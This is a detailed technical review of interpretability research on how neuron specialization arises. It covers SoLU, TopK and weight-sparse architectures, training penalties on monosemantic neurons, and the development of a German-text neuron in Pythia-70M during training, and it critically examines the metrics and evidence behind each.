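Elhage and colleagues checked this with a neuron that responds to "left" and "right", especially when these words specify a body part. One of them sorted about a thousand passages by whether they fitted this description, some drawn from across the neuron's range of activations before the LayerNorm and others from across its range afterwards. Unrelated text was much more common after the LayerNorm, particularly among the weaker activations. The person sorting knew which set each passage came from, so the judgment could be biased, but the difference looked too large to dismiss.

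The four-neuron example shows how this can happen. Suppose the neurons' inputs are (4, 0, 0, 0) on the word "left" and (1, 1, 0, 0) on some unrelated text, where the first two neurons share a different feature. Before the LayerNorm, the first neuron's activation on the unrelated text is 0.37, or 10% of its activation on "left". After the LayerNorm, it is 1 on the unrelated text and 1.73 on "left", so the ratio rises to 58%. A person who looks only at the activations before the LayerNorm would probably ignore the second feature, although the rest of the model receives a strong signal from it.

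Elhage and colleagues suggest that SoLU creates two tiers of features. Some are aligned with neurons and dominate whenever they are present. The rest are spread over many neurons and have a large effect only when no aligned feature is active. The second tier may be harder to study than the features of an ordinary model. Elhage and colleagues still consider SoLU an improvement because it let them understand neurons they could not interpret before.

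The researchers later lost confidence in the rating method. They explained in a note added to the paper that a neuron's strong activations show only whether it is monosemantic when strongly active. They had hoped that neurons that passed this test would usually be monosemantic over their whole range, but further experiments made them doubt this, especially for designs like SoLU that aim to make large activations monosemantic. The increase from 35% to 60% is therefore weak evidence that the neurons respond to only one feature, although it is good evidence about their strongest activations.

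### Why sparser activations did not solve the problem

Researchers at Anthropic then tried to prevent superposition by making activations sparser during training. In the most extreme case, Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This prevented features from being spread across several neurons, but individual neurons still responded to more than one feature.

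They explain this with a network that has a single neuron, which can only be on or off. Each input contains one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each feature is followed by its own token. The network has two ways to use the neuron:

- If the neuron is on only for A, the network predicts A's token with certainty. For the other three features, it gives each of their tokens a probability of 1/3. The average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82.
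- If the neuron is on for both A and B, the network always has two tokens left to choose from, each with a probability of 1/2. The average loss is ln 2, or about 0.69.

The polysemantic neuron gives the lower loss because it divides the inputs into two equal groups, which provides more information about the next token than separating one feature from the other three. Neither superposition nor accidental overlap at initialization contributes to this difference.

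The result depends on the loss function. If the network instead minimized the squared error between its predicted probabilities and the correct answer, the error would be 0.5 in both cases, so sharing would have no advantage. The toy models of superposition described earlier use squared error, while language models train on the loss −ln p. A toy network can therefore produce monosemantic neurons more readily than a language model under otherwise similar conditions.

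Bricken and colleagues concluded that changes to the architecture can't produce a fully monosemantic language model, and turned to sparse autoencoders. Their argument doesn't rule out designs that increase the share of interpretable neurons, and the SoLU ratings were meant to show only such an increase.

### Independent tests and later uses

Later studies have tested parts of the SoLU account, but none of those described here repeated the blinded comparison. The closest result is from OpenAI researchers, who found in 2023 that training models with different activation functions improved GPT-4's explanation scores. Their experiments included a "sparse activation function". The finding supports the claim that the activation function affects how easily neurons can be explained, but it doesn't confirm the size of SoLU's effect.

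Brown and colleagues tested whether SoLU changes the information in the residual stream. They "stitched" together small SoLU and GELU models, each with three or four layers, by feeding the stream from one model's early layers through a linear map into another model's later layers. They trained only this map. If the early layers provide the information that the later ones need, the combined model should still predict text well.

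Brown and colleagues found that feeding a SoLU model's residual stream into a GELU model increased the loss more than the reverse at every layer they tested. They conjecture that SoLU reduces the capacity of the model's hidden layers. This would fit the idea that aligning features with neurons has a drawback, even when the complete model performs as well as an ordinary one.

As a control, they also stitched models to themselves, where a map that leaves the stream unchanged would give a perfect result. The SoLU models came closer to that result than the GELU models, which suggests that maps into SoLU models are easier to train. Some of the difference between the two directions could therefore also reflect how easy the later layers are to connect to, rather than a lack of information in the SoLU stream. The study didn't rate any neurons.

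In *Preliminary Steps Toward Investigating the "Smearing" Hypothesis for Layer Normalizing*, a short project from a research hackathon, Bagiński, Xiang and colleagues (2023) looked directly for features hidden by LayerNorm. They took the smallest 10% of neuron activations in a one-layer SoLU model, ablated the corresponding values after the LayerNorm, and looked for cases where a small activation had a large effect on the loss. They found no distinct group of such cases. They also looked for tokens where the MLP layer mattered but no single neuron stood out. LayerNorm didn't amplify the activations on those tokens more than elsewhere.

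These results are weak evidence against hidden features. Bagiński and colleagues warn that they worked quickly and didn't check their results carefully. Their search for small activations with large effects could also miss a feature spread over hundreds of neurons, because each neuron would contribute only a little and might not stand out on a plot of activation against loss. A better test would remove the whole pattern of small activations at once and measure the combined effect.

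Foote and colleagues chose a SoLU model to test their program because they expected it to have fewer polysemantic neurons. They still found one neuron that responded to three unrelated phrases, one each in Dutch, English and Swedish. Their program used only passages from the 20 that activated each neuron most strongly, so this neuron was polysemantic even among its strongest activations, where SoLU should help most. They didn't run the program on a comparable GELU model, so we can't tell from their scores whether SoLU made neurons more predictable.

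Researchers are still interested in designing models to be interpretable. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) covers several approaches, including training with sparse features and with sparse weights.

### The missing study of checkpoints

All the SoLU experiments described here examined finished models, so they can't show how the neurons formed. No published study appears to have followed individual neurons across a SoLU model's training checkpoints.

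Researchers could study how interpretable neurons form during training using small SoLU models published by Neel Nanda, who worked on *Softmax Linear Units*. The models are on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and at least two of them, *SoLU_4L512W_C4_Code* and the larger *SoLU_10L1280W_C4_Code*, come with checkpoints and the initial weights.

SoLU becomes more selective as its inputs grow, even if their proportions stay the same, and in these checkpoints that could look like specialization. The larger activations are about 5 times the smaller ones for inputs of (0.4, 0.1, 0.4, 0.1), and about 80 times for inputs of (4, 1, 4, 1). If a neuron's input weight vector grew longer during training without changing direction, its strongest activations would stand out more from the rest. To distinguish this from learning a new feature, a study would have to measure the direction of the input weights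 as well as the activations before and after the LayerNorm.

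## Other architectures and training rules that change how neurons specialize

With SoLU, the neurons in a layer compete, but even the weakest keep small activations that the LayerNorm can amplify. Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025), in *TopK Language Models*, made the competition stricter by keeping only the 64 largest values in a layer and setting the rest to zero. They also examined their models at checkpoints during training, which the SoLU experiments didn't do.

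### Keeping only the largest values

The paper calls its units neurons, but they are dimensions of the residual stream, which ordinarily has no activation function. A TopK model applies one to the stream after every block except the last two. If τ is the k-th largest entry of the stream vector x, each entry becomes

yᵢ = f(xᵢ) if xᵢ ≥ τ, and 0 otherwise

where f is a simple function such as ReLU. With k = 2 and ReLU, the vector (3, 0.5, 2, −1) becomes (3, 0, 2, 0). Rotating the vector first would give a different result, so the stream now has a privileged basis, just as an MLP layer does.

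Training converged better when Takahashi and colleagues introduced the rule gradually. They multiplied the smaller values by a factor α, which fell steadily from 1 to 0 over the first 4,000 of 20,000 training steps. Halfway through this decrease, the example vector would become (3, 0.25, 2, 0). The models were completely sparse from step 4,000 onwards.

The models had 8, 16 or 24 layers and a stream of 1,024 or 2,048 dimensions. They trained on about 20 billion tokens of educational web pages. In the wider models, 64 values are about 3% of the stream. The table compares the largest TopK model with two ordinary models of the same width. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss, so lower is better. The other columns give accuracy in percent.

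| Model | Perplexity | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag | LAMBADA | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 8 layers | 11.22 | 58.1 | 32.8 | 31.9 | 51.1 |
| Ordinary, 24 layers | 9.33 | 64.1 | 37.5 | 38.8 | 53.2 |
| TopK, 24 layers | 11.63 | 32.6 | 27.9 | 35.1 | 52.3 |

Takahashi and colleagues conclude that the constraint doesn't materially harm performance, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. The TopK model has a higher perplexity than an ordinary model with a third as many layers. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions that mostly have four possible answers, the TopK model scores only slightly above the 25% or so expected from guessing. Its WinoGrande score is close to the ordinary model's, but both are near 50%, which is what guessing would score because each question has two possible answers. The loss gap between the two 24-layer models is 0.22, whereas SoLU models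 with LayerNorm mostly stayed within 0.01 of ordinary ones.

The small number of surviving values may explain only a minor part of the lost performance. In 8-layer models with 1,024 dimensions, perplexity was 14.67 without TopK, 16.13 with k = 64 and 15.81 with k = 512, so keeping half of the values instead of a sixteenth recovered only about a fifth of the loss. One possible reason is that a TopK block erases values that later layers might have needed, while an ordinary block only adds to the stream. If f is ReLU, the TopK block erases every negative value, however large k is.

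### Token entropy and semantic entropy

To measure how selective the units were, Takahashi and colleagues used token entropy. For each unit, they calculated the average activation μ on each token d in the vocabulary, divided these averages by their sum to get shares p, and computed

H = −Σ p_d ln p_d

H is 0 for a unit that is active on only one token and 10.4 for a unit that is equally active on all 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary. Raising e to the power of H gives the effective number of tokens over which the activation is spread.

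In the ordinary 24-layer model, average token entropy was about 9.4 in the first layers, dropped sharply around the sixth layer and rose to between 8 and 9 near the output. In the TopK models it stayed between 6 and 7, except in the last two layers, where the rule doesn't apply. An entropy of 6 to 7 means a typical TopK unit still spreads its activation over the equivalent of 400 to 1,100 tokens, compared with about 12,000 in the first layers of the ordinary model.

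Setting values to zero could produce a drop of this size even if the units had learned nothing more specific. Suppose a unit is equally active on every token, and TopK then removes its activation on all but a random 1/32 of them. Its entropy falls by ln 32, or about 3.5. For a stream of 1,024 dimensions, where TopK keeps 1/16 of the values, it falls by about 2.8. Either drop would account for at least most of the gap that Takahashi and colleagues observed. This arithmetic assumes that whether TopK keeps a unit's activation depends only on the token. If it also depends on the surrounding text, the unit is active some of the time on many more tokens, and the drop is smaller.

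The arithmetic also implies that the wider model should have lower entropy than the narrower one, and it does. A fairer baseline would be an ordinary model's stream with the same TopK rule applied, or a TopK model with random weights. The ordinary model's entropy also depends on how one treats negative values, because the shares make sense only if no average is negative, and ordinary stream values have both signs.

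Semantic entropy is meant to show whether the tokens that activate a unit most strongly are related in meaning. It uses the cosine similarity between the embeddings of every pair of tokens on which the unit's average activation exceeds a high threshold. These similarities go into a histogram with 1,000 bins, where pairs of common tokens get more weight, and the score is the histogram's entropy in bits. The ordinary model scored 4.3 to 4.4, and the TopK models scored 3.0 to 3.7.

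However, this entropy measures how varied the similarities are, not how high they are. If we leave out each token's similarity to itself, three equally common tokens with pairwise similarities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6 score log₂ 3, or about 1.6, because the similarities fall into three bins. Three unrelated tokens whose similarities are all 0.01 score 0, because the similarities fall into one bin. The entropy also tends to be lower when few tokens pass the threshold, because there are fewer pairs, so zeroing most activations could lower it.

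Interventions give more direct evidence that some units represent concepts. Takahashi and colleagues chose units with low semantic entropy and labelled them by reading the tokens that activated them most. They then added a constant to one unit at every position while the model continued "Once upon a time". Raising a unit labelled "number" produced number words with almost no grammar. Raising dimension 894 in layer 22, labelled "work", produced a repetitive passage about a power plant and a huge engine. These units clearly affect the text, but the published passage for "work" fits the label "machinery" about as well.

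### Following dimension 894 through training

In the last TopK layer, the lower end of both entropy distributions fell during training. Takahashi and colleagues interpret this as growing specialization. Some of the fall could again come from the rule itself, which became stricter over the first 4,000 steps. Any decline after that point can't be due to the gradual switch.

They then measured dimension 894's response to the token "work" at every layer and checkpoint. Up to about step 1,000, the dimension responded selectively only in the lower layers. Later in training, it did so in nearly all layers. At step 1,000, the model had seen about a billion tokens and α was still 0.75, so the smaller values kept three quarters of their size. The dimension's association with "work" therefore began while the model was still mostly dense.

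Like an MLP neuron, the dimension keeps its index between checkpoints, so it can be traced through training without matching. Separate sparse autoencoders trained on each checkpoint would need matching because they can learn different features. In the stream, the index also stays the same from layer to layer, which makes a value easy to follow through the model but complicates its interpretation. Once the token's embedding or an early layer puts a large value in dimension 894, the stream carries it forward unless TopK removes it or another layer overwrites it. The later layers may have learned only not to change it.

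Dimension 894 is also a single example, which the researchers chose because it was specialized in the finished model. They tested it on only one token, so the test can't show when it began to respond to related words such as "job". The test does record how one unit in a sparse model responded to that token at known points in training.

### Neurons without an activation function

TopK selection can also replace the activation function in the MLP layer. In *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, Schug (2026) proposed a layer called sgatlin, in which a separate gating network chooses a few neurons for each token. The layer's output is

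Σ gᵢ (uᵢ·x) vᵢ

where x is the layer's input, u and v are each neuron's input and output vectors, and g is its gating weight. The sum covers only the eight neurons with the highest gating weights. The full layer adds up several such groups. A neuron's activation is thus gᵢ(uᵢ·x), which resembles a SwiGLU activation without the Swish. Although each neuron is linear, the layer as a whole isn't, because a different token can select different neurons. The selection also singles out individual neurons, so they still form a privileged basis.

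Scoring every neuron separately would take a lot of computation in a very wide layer. Schug instead calculates two shorter lists of scores and matches each neuron to a pair of scores, one from each list. Two lists of 1,000 scores are enough to choose among a million neurons. In the largest models, each token used less than 0.1% of the parameters in these layers.

Schug compared language models of up to 4 billion parameters at four training budgets, measured in arithmetic operations. At equal compute, replacing ordinary MLP layers with sgatlin improved perplexity, so sparse neurons don't have to make a model worse. However, an sgatlin model needs more memory because it has many more parameters.

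Adding an activation function to the sgatlin neurons made the models worse. At the largest budget, models with 1.2 billion parameters had these perplexities:

| Function added to each neuron | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 18.19 |
| Swish | 20.64 |
| GELU | 20.84 |
| ReLU | 21.09 |

Schug's main comparison also includes ordinary GELU and SwiGLU layers but reports only their perplexity. Shazeer's original comparison of activation functions likewise measured performance. Neither study tested which kind of neuron was easier to explain, so neither shows whether the differences between ReLU, GELU and SwiGLU in toy networks also appear in language models.

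Schug trained a four-layer model on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, to study the interpretability of combinations of neurons rather than single ones. Each token's gating weights form a long list that is zero for all but the selected neurons, and the cosine distance between two lists shows how similar the selections are. In a two-dimensional map of selections from the second layer, forms of the verb "to be" fell close together, as did punctuation marks. Characters' names formed clusters near the pronouns.

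Schug also took a new sentence and looked up the most similar selections from other stories. For "dog", these included selections for other animals, and for the name "Max", other names. For "wore", even the closest selections were quite different and had no apparent connection in meaning.

Some of this grouping could occur without learning, since even a random gating network would tend to select similar neurons for repeated uses of the same token. The grouping of different names, or of different animals, is better evidence of learning. But this grouping doesn't show that any single neuron represents names, because each selection includes several neurons, and any of them may also be part of unrelated selections.

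### Removing most of the weights

Researchers can limit how many connections each neuron has, rather than how many neurons are active. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small models on Python code. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. At that sparsity, a neuron in a model with a 2,048-dimensional residual stream would read from about two dimensions on average.

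Scarce connections favour simple representations. Each neuron that uses a concept needs 50 weights to read it in full if the model spreads it over 50 dimensions of the residual stream, but only one weight if the model stores it in a single dimension.

After each Adam update, Gao and colleagues kept the largest entries in every weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with dense matrices and gradually kept fewer weights. Weights at zero still received gradients, so removed connections could come back. The models also had a milder limit on activations, with about one in four nonzero, so their interpretability doesn't come from sparse weights alone. Gao and colleagues report that weight sparsity let the models keep more activations without the features becoming polysemantic.

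They built 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could perform it, rather than counting how many neurons a person could explain. A circuit here is a set of neurons and other units, such as individual dimensions of the residual stream, together with the nonzero weights that connect them. To test a circuit, they replaced the activation of every unit outside it with that unit's average and required a task loss of at most 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.86 for the right answer.

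At equal loss on ordinary Python code, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in dense ones. Removing only the units in a circuit badly damaged performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

A small circuit can still contain units that a person can't understand, so Gao and colleagues examined three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. The circuit for closing strings has two MLP neurons in the first layer. One responds to any opening quotation mark, single or double, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head in a later layer uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string. These two neurons and the two attention channels they feed have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them.

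A second circuit counts how deeply Python lists are nested. It detects opening brackets, averages this signal over all preceding tokens and checks whether the average passes a threshold. From this description, Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The full model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability, which suggests that the two kinds of model may solve the task in similar ways.

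An explanation of what a unit does on one task may not hold on other text. When Gao and colleagues checked the string-closing circuit on the full range of training text, only some of its units were strictly monosemantic. In circuits for harder tasks, concepts were often spread over several units that also served other purposes, though less than in dense models. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition may be useful to a model even when connections are scarce. Their models, with thousands of units per layer, may instead have been too narrow. The three circuits were also among the simplest, so we can't infer from them what a typical neuron in these models is like.

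A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), tested single weights instead of neurons and found that a person could explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models, far more than in dense models such as Pythia-70M. This is consistent with sparse connections being easier to interpret, but explaining one connection doesn't explain everything its neuron responds to.

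Gao and colleagues' sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute for training and use as dense models with comparable abilities, partly because current hardware handles scattered nonzero weights badly and many neurons die during training. Making the weights sparser at a fixed model size improved interpretability but worsened the loss, while widening the model without adding nonzero weights improved both. The team hasn't scaled past tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable, and doesn't expect such models ever to match the best dense ones.

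They therefore also tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the two with linear maps, called bridges, that translate between their activations at each layer. In one test they changed the sparse model's signal for quote type and carried the change across the bridge. The dense model's probability of closing with a single quotation mark then rose steeply. The dense model evidently represents quote type somewhere, though not necessarily in a single neuron.

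### Suppressing monosemantic neurons

All of these methods treat specialized neurons as desirable. In *Learning from Emergence*, Wang, Di and colleagues (2024) instead suggest that larger models perform better partly because they have fewer monosemantic neurons, and that suppressing such neurons during training should improve smaller models too.

They started from an experiment on neurons that respond to French text in Pythia models. Disabling such a neuron increased the loss on French much more in the 70-million-parameter model than in the 6.9-billion-parameter one. Large models may rely less on monosemantic neurons in general, but it could equally be that a large model has several French neurons, so losing one matters less.

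To find monosemantic neurons while a model trains, Wang and colleagues defined the Monosemantic Scale of an activation z as

φ(z) = (z − z̄)² / S²

where z̄ and S² are the mean and variance of the neuron's earlier activations. The measure is cheap to calculate and doesn't require labelled text, but it only shows how unusual an activation is. Take a neuron with an activation of 1 on German text and 0 on everything else. If 1% of the text is German, φ is 99 on German tokens. If half of it is German, φ is 1 on every token, although the neuron is just as selective. A neuron that responds to both German and cooking recipes also gets a score of 99, provided that the two together make up 1% of the text.

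Simply replacing a high-scoring activation with the neuron's mean doesn't suppress the neuron. Later layers learn to manage without its signal, but the neuron's own weights either get no gradient or get one that makes the activation stronger. Wang and colleagues instead pass on

z′ = −z + (z̄ + z)

and treat the bracket as a constant when they calculate gradients. Suppose z is 7 and its mean is 1. The bracket is 8, so later layers receive 1. If a larger value would reduce the loss, training tries to raise z′, which it can do only by lowering z.

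They applied this mostly while fine-tuning existing models, and switched it off for testing. With BERT, the average score on GLUE, a set of language tasks, rose from 79.6 to 80.2, or to 80.5 when they tuned the method's settings. More than 40% of the larger gain came from CoLA, a task that tests judgments of grammar. For an image classifier with 88 million parameters, accuracy stayed at 85.1% without tuning and rose to 85.2% with it. In rainfall forecasting, one error measure fell from 1,003.4 to 1,003.3, or to 998.8 with tuning.

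It's unclear whether fewer monosemantic neurons caused these gains. A replacement rule that increased φ in one of the researchers' checks also slightly raised the average GLUE score, to 79.8. In the same check, their method lowered φ by an average of 0.013% after one update, compared with 0.003% in ordinary training. They attribute the small size of the change to a very low learning rate. For this check, they didn't read the text that activated the neurons or test the neurons with labelled concepts.

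Wang, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Towards Emergence*, extended the idea to pretraining. They first gave better evidence that the measure is related to selectivity. Neurons that probes had linked to a programming language had much higher φ on code in that language than on other code. In random samples of 1,000 neurons from each of six Pythia sizes, φ also stood out less on a neuron's top category of text as models grew. This supports the observation that strong, rare activations are less prominent in larger models, but it doesn't show that losing them improves a model.

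During training, they penalized unusually large deviations from the mean in the 2% of units with the highest φ in two middle layers. The penalty applied to the output of whole transformer blocks, so these units too are dimensions of the residual stream. The paper counts 1,048,576 units in a layer of the smallest model, which equals 512 stream dimensions times the 2,048 token positions in a training passage.

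They trained Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters for 14,300 steps, a tenth of the usual run. At each size, accuracy without worked examples in the prompt rose by about one percentage point on average across three question sets. The paper describes the gains as consistent across all datasets and scales, but with five examples in the prompt, the largest model's PIQA score fell from 68.4% to 68.2%.

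The gains are also hard to separate from noise. Every model scored below 25% on ARC-Challenge, where most questions have four answer choices, so guessing would have done as well or better. SciQ's test set has 1,000 questions, so a score near 65% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, though comparing two models on the same questions is somewhat more precise. Ordinary dropout, which randomly disables units during training, did better than the new penalty in some tests. Any benefit from the penalty may therefore come from a general reduction in overfitting or extreme values.

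### Encouraging monosemantic neurons

Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, reject the argument from model size. They found no steady trend across model sizes in a score based on each neuron's bias and the length of its input weights. The GPT-2 models with 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters scored higher than the one with 355 million, while GPT-Neo, with 2.7 billion, scored lower than all three. They point out that models of different sizes can differ in their training data and methods.

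This score treats a strongly negative bias as a sign that a neuron represents many features, but in the toy networks of Jermyn and colleagues, the monosemantic neurons were the ones with negative biases.

Yan and colleagues then looked at how a single model changes under direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains it on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely. In three GPT-2 models, DPO raised the score in the earlier layers. Llama models have no biases, so for them the researchers measured "decorrelation" instead, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the activations for different inputs. DPO raised this too. They then added a penalty on correlated activations to DPO. The table shows the percentage of answers that GPT-3.5 judged to meet the goal of their dataset, with ordinary DPO before the arrow and DPO with the penalty after it.

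| Model | Avoiding toxic text | Reframing negative thoughts | Avoiding sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 44.0 → 56.0 | 45.6 → 53.3 | 11.1 → 22.2 |
| Llama-2-7B chat | 30.0 → 43.0 | 69.5 → 75.8 | 68.0 → 74.0 |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct | 56.0 → 57.0 | 78.3 → 84.2 | 13.3 → 17.8 |

These gains are much larger than those from suppressing monosemantic neurons, but some of the tests may be small. All the sycophancy scores for the first model are multiples of 1/45, so the rise from 11.1% to 22.2% could reflect as few as five more answers. Yan and colleagues also tried replacing the activation function in a Llama model with ReLU to make activations sparser, and the model collapsed. This shows that changing the function after pretraining is difficult, but it doesn't show how neurons would develop in a model trained with ReLU from the start.

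The larger problem is that decorrelation doesn't measure monosemanticity. Suppose two neurons have activations of (1, 0) on one input and (0, 1) on another. The vectors are perpendicular, and each neuron responds to one input. Rotating both by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). These are still perpendicular, so they are just as decorrelated, but now both neurons respond to both inputs. In Llama models, the measurement leaves out the gate, so it doesn't use the neurons' full activations. Yan and colleagues themselves offer another explanation for the better scores: the penalty reduces overfitting when there are few preference examples.

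The two sides therefore contradict each other less directly than their conclusions suggest. One side's method penalizes unusually large activations and the other's penalizes similar activation vectors, and the rotated vectors above would do well under both penalties. To test the dispute, researchers would have to change the share of neurons that pass a test such as rating or probing, keep the rest of training the same, and compare performance. The comparison of ordinary models with SoLU models that have LayerNorm comes closest, and it showed no clear overall difference in performance.

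## One neuron followed from start to finish: German text in Pythia-70M

The most detailed account of how an interpretable neuron forms in a model with a standard architecture comes from Quirke and colleagues, who followed one neuron for German text through the training of Pythia-70M. Their 2023 study covers a single training run of a very small model. The largest current models have thousands of times as many parameters, and recent models mostly use gated neurons instead of Pythia's plain GELU units.

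*Pythia-70M* saw some German because its training data, the Pile, includes proceedings of the European Parliament in several languages. The model could therefore lower its loss by predicting German better, even though EleutherAI's model card describes the Pythia models as English-language only. Earlier work had found a German neuron in the finished model. Quirke and colleagues used checkpoints from training to find out when it formed and when the rest of the model began to rely on it.

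### The test text

Quirke and colleagues took 2,000 German and 2,000 English passages from the parliamentary proceedings. Both sets cover parliamentary business, so a neuron can't easily separate them by topic. The tests don't include the other languages in the proceedings or other kinds of German, such as novels.

Researchers probed every neuron for German, then ablated neurons by fixing each one's activation at its mean on English text. When the model reads German, this ablation both withholds information and gives later layers a value typical of English.

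To learn what the later layers do with the neuron's signal, the researchers searched for German trigrams (sequences of three tokens) that the model predicted well with the neuron intact and much worse with it ablated. They kept only those for which most of the drop in performance came through later layers. They tested each candidate by placing it after 20 random tokens drawn from the 100 most frequent German ones. These tokens are recognisably German but don't form a sentence, so the model has little to base its prediction on except the trigram and the language around it.

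This left 189 trigrams, which can't show what share of all German trigrams depends on the neuron.

### The timeline in training steps

The table converts the study's checkpoint numbers to training steps, again counting the untrained model as checkpoint 0:

| Checkpoint | Step | Tokens seen (billions) | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 512 | 1.1 | Most German neurons appear, and the model learns to predict the trigrams |
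| 13 | 3,000 | 6.3 | Neuron 669 in layer 3 reaches an F1 score of 0.90 |
| 15 | 5,000 | 10.5 | Most of the early German neurons no longer separate the languages well |
| 20 | 10,000 | 21 | Ablating neuron 669 raises the loss on German text by 0.4% |
| 30 | 20,000 | 42 | Neuron 669 reaches an F1 score of 0.97 |
| 100 | 90,000 | 189 | Ablating neuron 669 raises the loss on German text by over 10% |

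The conversion from checkpoint numbers to training steps assumes the current release of Pythia. Biderman and colleagues note that an earlier release lacked the closely spaced early checkpoints, so checkpoint 10 in that release would fall at around step 10,000. The model here probably came from the current release, because its loss on both English and German dropped steeply around checkpoint 10, and language models normally make that kind of progress much earlier than step 10,000.

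The early improvement took less than 1% of the training run. Only three checkpoints cover steps 256 to 1,000, too few to tell whether the German neurons, the trigrams and the model's general abilities improved together or one after another, a few hundred steps apart.

### Whether the learning-rate warm-up caused the early jump

Quirke and colleagues point out that the jump may be a side effect of how Pythia was trained. The learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, rises in a straight line from zero at the start of training. According to *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026), this warm-up lasts 1,430 steps. Pythia-70M's maximum rate is 0.001.

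The learning rate is still rising at step 512, when it is only 36% of its maximum, so the weights can move little at first. The first 256 steps add up to the same total learning rate as about 23 steps at the maximum, while the 744 steps from 256 to 1,000 add up to about 327. If an ability improved in proportion to the accumulated learning rate, a plot by checkpoint number would show it hardly changing for the first nine checkpoints and then appearing to jump, even though the way the model learned had not suddenly changed.

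Other work suggests that warm-up isn't the whole explanation. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) reports that different language models go through similar phases, in which their predictions first follow the frequencies of single tokens and later those of longer sequences. A pattern this general is unlikely to come from one model's training schedule, although warm-up could still affect how early and how steeply each phase begins.

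There is also a theoretical reason to expect jumps. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* studies a simplified two-layer transformer that learns to predict tokens from the few tokens before them. The gradient almost vanishes at solutions that use too few preceding tokens, so training can stay near one of them for a long time and then move quickly to a better one, without any change in the learning rate. The result concerns patterns that the model picks up within a passage, so it may not apply to German trigrams stored in a model's weights.

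A better test would be to retrain Pythia-70M twice, once with a much shorter warm-up and once with a much longer one. If the jump moved with the end of the warm-up, the schedule would be the likely cause. The test would also need more frequent checkpoints. In 2026, researchers studying a different early change retrained a larger Pythia model to get them. Their *Pythia-160M Retrained (seed 42), dense checkpoints* includes weights saved every 50 steps through part of early training.

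### Neurons that separate German only briefly

Neuron 669 was one of 229 neurons, about 2% of the model's neurons, that reached an F1 score of 0.85 at some point. Most reached their highest scores around step 512, and the typical score then fell steeply by step 5,000. Neuron 669 kept improving until step 20,000. If a probe makes the same number of mistakes in each language, its F1 score equals the share of samples it classifies correctly, so the rise from 0.90 to 0.97 would mean its error rate fell from 10% to 3%.

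When Quirke and colleagues ablated the 229 neurons one at a time, most of the ablations had no noticeable effect on the loss in either language. These neurons may still have mattered as a group, since the others could have made up for the loss of any one. Ablating all the German neurons together at step 512 or 1,000 would test this.

Quirke and colleagues don't know why so many of these neurons form or why most disappear. They may be a by-product of learning token frequencies. German and English have different common tokens, and a model that has learned little else may represent this difference as a strong direction in its residual stream. Many neurons would then separate the two languages because their input vectors happened to point partly in that direction. As the model learned more specific patterns, training could give most of those neurons other functions. Nobody appears to have tested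 this explanation.

Ranadive and colleagues found a similar pattern in image classifiers, where some neurons respond to a single class of image early in training and later lose this selectivity. Ablating those neurons mattered early in training, unlike ablating most of the German neurons.

It is also unclear whether 229 is typical. The model card of EleutherAI's *pythia 160m seed1* shows that versions of Pythia-70M trained from other random seeds come with the same 154 checkpoints, so researchers could repeat the count on these versions without training new models.

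### Detecting German before the model uses it

Neuron 669 was a good detector of German after 2% of training, but the model relied on it very little then. Between steps 10,000 and 90,000, the harm to performance from ablating it grew at least 25-fold.

The probe can't detect this growth because its score depends only on how well a threshold separates the activations. A neuron with an activation of 0.1 on German and 0 on English gets a perfect F1 score, and so does one with activations of 10 and 0. But the second neuron contributes 100 times as much to the stream if their output vectors have the same length. A neuron can thus become more important because its activations grow, its output vector changes, or later layers respond to it more strongly.

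On ordinary German text, the direct and indirect effects of ablating the neuron both became large.

The direct effect comes from the neuron's output vector, which raises the logits of frequent German tokens and barely changes those of frequent English tokens. This boost helps even if the neuron carries no information about which German word comes next. Suppose the model gives German tokens a total probability of 0.6, and the neuron adds 1 to all their logits. The total rises to 0.80, so each German token becomes about a third more likely. If the next token is German, the loss falls by 0.29.

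The indirect effect can come only from the layers after the neuron, of which there are two if layers are numbered from 0, as is usual in this kind of work. On the 189 trigrams, the damage from ablating the neuron came mainly from this indirect effect, but the researchers had selected the trigrams partly for that reason.

The trigrams are more informative about timing. The model learned to predict nearly all of them during the early jump, and its loss on them improved only slightly afterwards. Until about step 20,000, ablating neuron 669 made almost no difference to these predictions. By the end of training, ablating it more than doubled the loss, so the model had come to depend on the neuron for predictions it had previously made without it. Because the loss is −ln p, doubling it squares the probability, so a probability of 0.5 would fall to 0.25.

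Quirke and colleagues call the result a second-order circuit, a circuit formed from parts that already exist and work separately. One part detects German, and the other recognises the start of a common German trigram and promotes its continuation. Over tens of thousands of training steps, the second part gradually comes to work only when the first is active. They had called this a "hierarchical feature" in their abstract for a 2023 workshop.

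Only the German detector is an interpretable neuron. The trigram patterns are spread across neurons in the later layers, so no single neuron corresponds to a given trigram.

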